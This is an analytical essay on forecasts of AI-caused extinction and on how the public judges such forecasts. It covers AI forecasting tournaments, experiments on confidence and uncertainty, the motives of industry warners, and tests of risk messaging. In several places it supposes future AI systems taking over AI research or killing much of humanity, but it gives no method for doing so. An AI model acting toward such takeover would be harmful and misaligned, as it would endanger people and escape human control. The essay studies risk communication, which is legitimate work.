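A sceptic who wants evidence of skill might ask forecasters about disasters smaller than extinction, because people would survive to check the forecasts. This is part of the idea behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a new project involving Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments produced the superforecasters. According to Harford, AIRO has AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Observers can see whether the smaller losses occur, which may be informative about the larger ones.

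AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including war and disease, at 8.5% by 2050. Hubinger's minimum estimate for extinction by 2036 is higher than all three figures, even though extinction is a worse outcome and 2036 is 14 years before 2050.

AI forecasters have a good short-range record. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the best systems performed about as well as superforecasters. Developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, test its forecasts against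 what happened, and adjust it, which they can't do with a person.

That record covers questions that close within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody has established how well AI systems forecast decades ahead, and that both they and the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier this summer, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026. If they underestimate progress because they start from historical rates and adjust only slightly, AIRO's figures for 2050 could be too low for the same reason. Some experts Astral Codex Ten consulted think the misses are a single run of related errors rather than a sign of a lasting flaw.

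Estimating the frequency of large disasters from that of small ones is even less certain, because a few small accidents could not show how quickly frequency falls as deaths rise. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes an accident with at least 1,000 deaths once a decade. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, nearly six tenfold increases from 1,000. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents half as frequent, one would expect a disaster of that size about once in 600 years, but if each makes them a fifth as frequent, one would expect it about once in 130,000 years.

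The blogger titotal makes a deeper objection in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend fitted to them would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe present technology, whereas the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. Small asteroid impacts are a fair guide to large ones because the same physics governs both, but an accident with a faulty medical program may have little in common with a takeover by superintelligence. AIRO can therefore show who is good at forecasting harm from current AI, and provide early evidence if that harm starts to grow quickly, but it can't confirm or refute a forecast like Hubinger's.

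### How audiences treat confident speakers

How confident forecasters sound affects how people judge them. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to evaluate two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. This often works in daily life, because people who know a subject are usually surer about it.

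Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility once listeners discover a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave participants testimony from a mock trial in which some witnesses were surer of their memories than others. Participants at first found the confident witnesses more credible. When they learned that a witness had been wrong about a detail, they lost more trust if the witness had been sure of it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Participants seemed to be judging whether witnesses knew the limits of their knowledge.

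In the first study in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants could see how accurate their advisers had been, and they gave low ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. In the second, information about accuracy was missing or cost money, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in paying to see the adviser's record.

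Audiences for extinction forecasts are in much the same position as those in the second study. No one would be left to see such a forecast come true, and ten years of survival would barely count against a 10% forecast. The claim in the book's title can't be tested unless somebody builds superintelligence. Forecasters can also choose what feedback the public sees. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, who built a reputation by heavily advertising his successes even though his methods worked poorly.

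These experiments suggest that a forecaster who cared only about being influential in the next few years would do well to sound certain. That doesn't mean forecasters who sound certain are insincere or wrong, but a listener persuaded by someone's certainty should check how accurate that person's earlier forecasts turned out to be.

Showing confidence through manner seems less risky than expressing it in words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues showed participants overconfident people who expressed their confidence either in words or through their manner, such as voice and posture. Both kinds made a good first impression. After participants learned how these people had performed, they thought less of those who had claimed too much in words than of cautious people. Those who had shown confidence only through their manner kept their advantage, probably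 because they had made no claim that anyone could prove false. A scientist who says "about 10%" in a grave, steady voice may therefore gain much of the benefit of confidence without overstating the probability.

### Admitting uncertainty

Many scientists fear that audiences will trust them less if they admit doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, given as a single figure, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true value might be higher or lower. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly with the verbal warning and hardly at all with the range. These statistics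 described the present, and agencies can calculate a margin of error for them, which no one can do for AI extinction.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) is more relevant to extinction forecasts because it deals with the future. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice allowed for uncertainty than the one who predicted a definite outcome. An adviser could thus say firmly that the chance was 70% without being rated lower, as long as he did not express doubt about himself.

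Howe and colleagues (2019) found a limit to this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. A representative sample of Americans read a prediction of how much global warming would raise sea levels. Those who saw a best and a worst case along with the most likely figure trusted the scientists more and accepted the message more readily than those who saw only the most likely figure. Adding only the worst case did not have this effect. The gain from the full range disappeared when the text also included a statement that storm surges made the total effect impossible to predict.

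Hubinger's "more than 10%" also gives only one end of a range, but it is the lower end, while Howe's example gave the upper. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate resembles the sentence about storm surges. If the climate result carries over, Hubinger would gain trust by adding a maximum, and Hinton may lose some by being honest.

Later evidence is partly consistent with this. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that reporting measured uncertainty, such as an error range, usually did no harm and sometimes helped, whereas reporting disagreement among scientists often reduced trust. A forecaster of AI extinction who gives an honest range is to some extent reporting both, since the range is wide mainly because experts disagree.

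No published experiment seems to have varied only the confidence of an AI extinction forecast. The results for sea level forecasts and stock tips may well hold in the same direction, but they give little basis for guessing the size of the effects. Sea levels have a long record of measurements, stock tips soon prove right or wrong, and many more people accept climate science than accept a short deadline for extinction.

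### Wording the forecast

Taken together, the experiments favour a definite event and deadline, a number with both ends of its range, and a firm delivery that keeps the doubt in the number. A forecaster who shared Hubinger's view might say:

"I put the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at about 15%, and I could defend anything from 10% to 30%. Most of that 15% depends on AI systems taking over AI research. If they still need people for most of that research at the end of 2028, I will halve my estimate."

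The last two sentences matter because decision makers can do little with a probability alone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with a company that builds such AI systems, argues that they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. The dated condition also gives the audience some of the feedback that an extinction forecast can't provide, because anyone can ask the forecaster for an explanation if 2029 comes and she doesn't halve her estimate.

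Such a statement is long, so a newspaper might cut it to "15%" or to "AI could kill everyone". A short, alarming version spreads further. When Fortune (2026) asked why Coxon's resignation had drawn more attention than earlier ones, it noted, among other differences, that a senior colleague had publicly backed him with a figure.

Colbourn (2026) went further in *AI Risk timelines*, proposing that campaigners lead with the date by which there is a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), instead of the usual 50%. In January he thought that date was 2026. This makes sense as advice about when to take precautions, but by his own figure there was a 90% chance that the year would end without AGI. If the chance stayed at 10% and a campaigner repeated the warning every January, the chance of five years in a row without AGI would be about 59% (0.9⁵). Many listeners would count those years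 as five false alarms, even if each warning had been correct.

How much a loss of credibility matters depends on the forecast. Someone who expects the decisive choices within two years may think his future credibility is worth risking now, because it will be useless if nobody acts in time. If he is wrong about the timing, other people who warn about AI will lose credibility too, including those who gave careful probabilities and later dates.

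## Whether the speakers are believed to mean it

Listeners may reject even a carefully worded probability if they suspect the forecaster has another motive for giving it. Some suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. Others think the speakers can't believe their own warnings, because they keep building AI. A separate complaint is that talk of extinction, sincere or not, distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

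Distrust of AI companies' leaders is common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in them and 29% have "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% have a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and be concerned. Distrust therefore does not necessarily mean that people discount the warnings, and someone who thinks that executives are reckless has more reason to fear what they build. The question also covered trust in general. When Politico's pollsters asked more directly about motives, only 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

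### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a technology by accepting its makers' claims about its power. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Meta wants investors to believe that its advertising is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats that sales pitch, and if the advertising is ordinary, both the critic and the company are wrong. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel.

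Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to the industry's own people, using it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. His article appeared on 8 October on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign group. He complains that neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered evidence, and that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for any. He writes that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of that coverage. When insiders announce a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or a share sale is coming. When they call for regulation, he suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies support rules that hurt smaller rivals more.

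Jones is right that interviewers should ask for evidence, but he goes too far when he writes that there is none for recursive self-improvement. In his September essay, Pachocki cited internal results at OpenAI. Outsiders can't inspect those results, and a reader who distrusts OpenAI may discount them, but METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete come from outside the companies. Jones also calls the existential threat "very real", meaning rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He mostly objects to how the industry talks about the danger.

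The suspicion of regulatory capture makes economic sense. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. The large company could therefore profit from a law that seems to restrain it. This could explain a call for licences or audits, but not Soares's call for a halt, which would take away the leading companies' main business.

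A claim can serve the speaker and still be true. A roofer who reports a leak will earn money if the owner believes him, so the owner should get a second opinion, but the roof may well leak. How much a self-serving warning should change a listener's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger isn't. Suppose a listener starts from the 1 in 52 chance suggested by the record of failed predictions. If AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 1.9%. If they would warn in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it isn't, the ratio is 1.5 and her estimate should rise to about 2.9%. The warnings should lower her estimate only if she thinks the companies warn less often when the danger is real.

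The warnings have not made AI popular. Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet* cites an NBC News survey in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran ranked lower on the survey's list. Some investors, however, may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Investment and talk of extinction grew together after 2022, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of several sceptical arguments, proposes a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made more people worry.

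Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, also voiced the worry seven years before ChatGPT was released, so he can hardly have invented it to sell the product. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that in 2015 he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, and the second half of the sentence won't reassure anyone who suspects his motives.

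The people who give these warnings also have different things to gain. In an article about Soares, the Vietnamese news site Soha notes that alarming stories have brought him and Yudkowsky press attention, book contracts and access to politicians.

| Speaker | Possible gain from being believed | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | investment, recruits, rules that hurt smaller rivals | public goodwill, strict regulation or a ban |
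| Former employee, such as Coxon | attention, work with a safety group | shares, future jobs in the industry |
| Academic, such as Bengio | attention, research money | reputation, if the alarm looks foolish |
| Campaigner, such as Soares | donations, book sales, political access | a career in the industry |

A coming share sale might explain what a chief executive says, but it can't explain what Bengio says, because he runs a nonprofit. A critic can find a motive for everyone in the table, and a believer could find one for every sceptic, so having a motive doesn't distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones. But speakers with different interests aren't necessarily independent witnesses. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, and many people in the field formed their views by reading the same few authors. Ten of them may be repeating one argument, and if it is wrong, all ten are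 mistaken.

### Why the companies that warn keep building

According to Blaze Media, the warnings can sound to the average voter like a game of Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun ask for trust. Someone who really thought a product had a 10% chance of killing everyone, including his own children, would surely stop making it.

The companies reply that if one of them stopped, the others would go on. Anthropic has described its existence as a bet based on this reasoning. Its founders thought powerful AI was probably coming whatever they did, and they wanted developers who cared about safety to be at the front. On this view, a company that withdraws doesn't remove the danger and may leave less careful developers in the lead, so a company can believe the forecast and still keep building.

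Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the company's presence affects its rivals. Suppose a careful company thinks the risk of extinction is 12% if it stays out of the race. If it joins, it has one chance in four of building superintelligence first, and it thinks it could cut the risk to 8% in that case. If its rivals carry on as before, the total risk is

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12% = 11%

so joining helps. But a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. If hurrying raises the risk from their systems to 14%, the total becomes

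0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 14% = 12.5%

and the company has made things worse by trying to help. With these figures it does harm once it pushes its rivals' risk above about 13.3%. Nobody can measure any of these quantities, and a company that earns billions by staying in the race will be tempted to choose favourable ones.

A further objection is that every company can give the same reply. OpenAI and Anthropic can each keep going because the other would, so neither has to stop. The reply may be true for each company, given what the others are doing, but that makes it a reason for a binding agreement. It doesn't excuse opposing rules that would restrain all of a company's competitors at once, provided they could be enforced abroad as well as at home. Listeners can therefore test whether a company sincerely wants to slow down by checking whether it says on what terms it would do so and supports laws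 that would hold its rivals to the same terms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments*, some technology executives resist regulation while recommending that the industry regulate itself. The fear of being overtaken can't justify that, although an executive might honestly think a particular law was badly written.

Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, although both say AI could kill everyone. Staying in the industry is therefore weak evidence of whether someone believes the forecast, because the decision also depends on whether they think they can do more good from inside.

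### What a sacrifice can show

Economists call an action a costly signal when it would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but few people who didn't believe it would give up a large sum of money to seem sincere.

Coxon reportedly left before his equity had vested, giving up company shares he would have owned if he had stayed longer. An employee who exaggerated the power of AI to raise Anthropic's value would normally wait until he owned the shares, so the timing is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. It isn't conclusive, because people leave jobs for several reasons and fame can make up for part of the loss. A belief that money may soon be useless doesn't explain the sacrifice. For someone who put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10%, shares that would be worth $1 million that year if humanity survived would still have an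 expected value of $900,000. If Coxon gave up a large sum, conscience is a likelier explanation than a calculation that the shares weren't worth waiting for.

Soha reports that Soares has a 401(k), an employer-run American retirement account, from his time at Google, and that he has paid nothing into it for about ten years. Given his forecast of more than 50%, he expects to have less than half the usual use for any money he saves. His decision not to contribute follows from his forecast much more directly than Coxon's resignation would from a 10% forecast.

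This signal is weaker than it first appears, though. People generally can't keep paying into a former employer's 401(k), so how much Soares is sacrificing depends on whether he saves for old age in some other way. He also got the publicity at once but wouldn't feel the lack of savings for decades. Soha's article also objects that the money won't matter if AI kills everyone, but Soares will badly miss it if AI doesn't. By that reasoning, even a person who gives extinction a 60% chance should save something, unless he has a better use for the money now, such as trying to prevent the disaster.

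Both actions are evidence about what the two men believe, but sincere people can be wrong. In 2011 some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May. Their sacrifice showed that they meant it, but it was no evidence about the date, because they would have believed Camping just as firmly whether or not he was right.

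Coxon's belief may be stronger evidence than theirs, since his work on pretraining may have shown him things that outsiders haven't seen. Suppose researchers in his position are twice as likely to come to fear extinction if the danger is real as if it isn't. A listener who is certain of his sincerity should then double her odds from 1:51 to 2:51, which raises her probability from 1.9% to about 3.8%. A larger sacrifice shouldn't raise it further, because it would only be more evidence that he believes what he says. She should also remember that the press reports on people who resign in alarm and seldom on colleagues who have seen the same things and kept working, though those colleagues are imperfect witnesses too, since they are paid to stay. Soares's case rests mostly on published arguments, which readers can judge directly, so they learn almost nothing more about AI from his retirement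 savings.

### How audiences judge motives and conduct

Experiments confirm that audiences care about a speaker's interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams compared a convicted criminal with a prosecutor. Participants read an interview in which either the criminal or the prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which would have been bad for him. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the result to illustrate why people trust a speaker who seems to have nothing to gain.

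A chief executive who says his product could kill everyone seems to be arguing against his own interest, like the criminal who wants stronger courts. But the criminal's interest was obvious, whereas people disagree about whether fear of AI helps AI companies. A listener who thinks the warning will hurt sales will probably believe the executive is being honest, while one who has read Jones may take the same warning as advertising. The 1966 result probably applies better to a former employee who has given up his shares, because his motives are easier to judge.

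Two other experiments, reported in *Values in environmental research*, suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values risk losing some credibility. The effect varied, and there was some evidence that it depended on whether the scientists' conclusions ran against those values. An AI researcher who hoped the technology would succeed but concluded it was dangerous might therefore be more convincing than one who had always disliked it.

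The best evidence on whether speakers have to follow their own advice to be believed comes from climate research. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) summarises two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans, published that year by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber. Each participant read one of 18 invented stories, chosen at random, about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. The stories differed in how much the researcher flew or drove, or how much energy they used at home. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher with low home energy use scored 0.55 on average, and one with high use scored 0.00. Participants who read about the high-use researcher also said they were less likely to save energy themselves. The effects were large whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

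Part of the gap comes from the scale itself. Two of its six statements were that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with the advice and that he had good reasons for his behaviour, so participants who merely noticed the inconsistency would have lowered the score. But the speaker's conduct also affected answers to other questions. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and got scores of 0.51 and 0.07. People were also more likely to support a public policy, such as a carbon tax, when the scientist who proposed it had a low carbon footprint. In a second study, a scientist who had cut a large footprint regained much of the lost credibility.

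If the same is true of AI, company heads will lose a good deal of credibility by building what they warn about, even if their reply about rivals is correct. Coxon resembles the reformed scientist, since he helped build these systems for three years before he stopped. The comparison is limited because the participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and they reported only their intentions, which people don't always act on. The climate researcher was also asking the audience to make changes he had failed to make himself, while Hubinger isn't asking his audience to stop building AI themselves.

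More visible commitment doesn't reliably change opinions about policy. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. They predicted an effect on support for oil and gas drilling, but the descriptions did not reduce it. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, still described the evidence on scientists' activism as thin. Coxon's resignation may have made people more confident that he was sincere without increasing their support for a particular law.

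### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risks, quotes the editorial and answers it. A House of Lords committee similarly warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's view, adds that concentrating on extinction suits rich countries better than poor ones, where AI's immediate effects could matter far more. The Wire Science suggests that AI companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

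The charge that talk of extinction distracts from other problems doesn't bear on whether the forecast is true. If the chance of extinction within ten years were 10%, it would deserve a great deal of attention, even if other problems got less. People who call it a distraction usually assume the chance is far smaller, and they need a separate argument for that.

*Examining Popular Arguments* divides the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction into two steps. Such talk would have to produce certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and those effects would have to reduce attention to present harms. The paper questions both steps. Companies do talk about present harms, at least those that could damage their brands. OpenAI's agreements to limit what people could disclose covered harms of every kind, which would be odd if the company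 wanted to use talk of extinction as a cover. But the paper accepts that such talk could distract people if it was very abstract, dealt only with future systems and openly played down present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

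Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second rise could have been chance. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

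One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none was true. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was also compatible with no change. A small distraction effect remains possible, but these experiments give little reason to expect one.

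Participants also rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of present harms, which is strange if they were imagining everyone dying. Perhaps they pictured something milder, or gave both high scores on a scale that didn't go high enough to separate them.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her experiments measured opinions just after participants read a few headlines. Participants could rate every problem highly, because caring about one didn't use up anything they needed for another.

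Because newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff, extinction could crowd out present harms even if no reader cared less about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but leave open the effect on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

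Researchers could test that by counting hearings. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold ten hearings on AI a year, all on present harms, and now holds four on extinction. If it still holds ten in total, extinction has taken time from present harms. If it now holds fifteen, eleven are on present harms such as bias, fraud and job losses, one more than before. But the committee might have held even more of those without the talk of extinction, so researchers would also need to compare it with similar committees that had heard less such talk.

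## Which messages change belief, concern and action

A listener may trust a forecaster completely and still find it hard to believe that a computer program could kill her. She can't remember anything like it, and she can't tell from the word "extinction" how it would happen or what she could do about it. PauseAI gives its campaigners a long list of reasons people resist the idea, including a habit of expecting life to go on as normal and a dislike of thinking about death. These may explain some of the disbelief, but they have no bearing on whether the forecast is true. People also find false claims hard to believe, and a sceptic who has weighed the evidence doesn't need a psychological explanation any more than a believer does.

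### What makes the claim hard to take in

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Outside fiction, there are no examples of AI causing an extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. These data concern AI specifically, but they show only what people looked up.

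Researchers have tried to supply the missing experience for other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure happens to them. One experiment, with 1,007 adults, used a story about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training, and another, with 894, used one about a cyberattack on satellites. People who wrote their own story felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 of a standard deviation in the satellite experiment, but only by 0.16 in the other, which concerned science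 funding.

Climate letters had even less effect on policy views. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or a letter from the future, in some cases written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. A personal story about AI could likewise make extinction feel closer without changing which policies people support. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected views on satellites to shift more than views on science funding because satellites are less polarising, but AI is becoming a partisan subject.

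The bare forecast also leaves out the steps between software and mass death. Describing them answers a reasonable question, but it can also persuade people merely because a detailed story seems more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The average answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. A listener who finds a detailed scenario such as "AI 2027" more believable than the plain claim may be making the same mistake, since every added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

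Many people also misjudge exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After one year, the system can do tasks that take eight hours. After two years the length is 64 hours, and after three it is 512, or about three months of full-time work. Someone who saw the first year's rise of seven hours and expected the same rise each year would predict 22 hours after three years, about 4% of the correct figure.

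Errors of that size are common. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) that often two-thirds of their participants gave less than a tenth of the right answer. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans were treating coronavirus cases as growing roughly linearly. Warning them about the mistake increased their support for social distancing (*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth*, 2020). Both findings come from outside AI, and the correction helps only if the growth continues. Von Foerster understood exponential growth well, but his curve still gave the wrong population for 2026. A longer task length is also not the same as a higher chance of extinction.

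The idea that people avoid messages about death has weaker support. Trippenbach and colleagues take it from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people hold more firmly to their existing worldview and dismiss whatever challenges it. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI. The theory is also disputed. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) failed to reproduce one of its best-known results with about 2,200 participants in 21 laboratories, though some supporters of the theory objected to the analysis.

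### Which themes people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times and so saw every message about three times. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

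Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These rankings can help a campaigner choose a theme for a leaflet, but the scores are only relative because respondents had to choose between messages. Someone who found all 18 convincing could have given the same answers as someone who found them all ridiculous. The survey did not measure whether a message changed readers' estimates of the risk, or whether they later signed or wrote anything.

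The test also included only three messages about extinction, and a single message can skew a theme's average. One line about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without that line, respondents picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst. An extinction message that named a date, a mechanism and something to do might have scored differently. Preferring the jobs messages also doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but seldom saw losing it to AI as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

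### What moves people's estimates

In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% then said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Such self-reports may overstate the message's effect, because readers can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

Arguments appear to have smaller effects when people give a probability before and after reading them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each gave a probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of 11 arguments, and gave a probability again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average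 rise was about 1.3%. In an early round that printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same.

One of the 11 arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. Either they weren't reading closely or they were rating something other than the strength of the argument, so a rating of "compelling" is poor evidence that a message has informed anyone. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised risk estimates more than arguments about hostile new agents. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post suggested this was because the appeal mentioned a 5% risk, while the median respondent had started at 11%.

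Some randomised experiments have found clearer effects. Johanna ran one for a master's dissertation at Oxford, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article stressed efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from the dangers to those efforts. The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated extinction risk as extremely high, against 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. This result is evidence against the idea that people generally shut out messages about death.

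The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested likewise raised ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test that compared articles describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", with versions that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference on nearly every question. Another 97 of the 815 participants read excerpts about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control, the question closest to the extinction forecast, was inconclusive. It also comes from comparing the same people before and after reading, so part of the change could come from answering similar questions twice.

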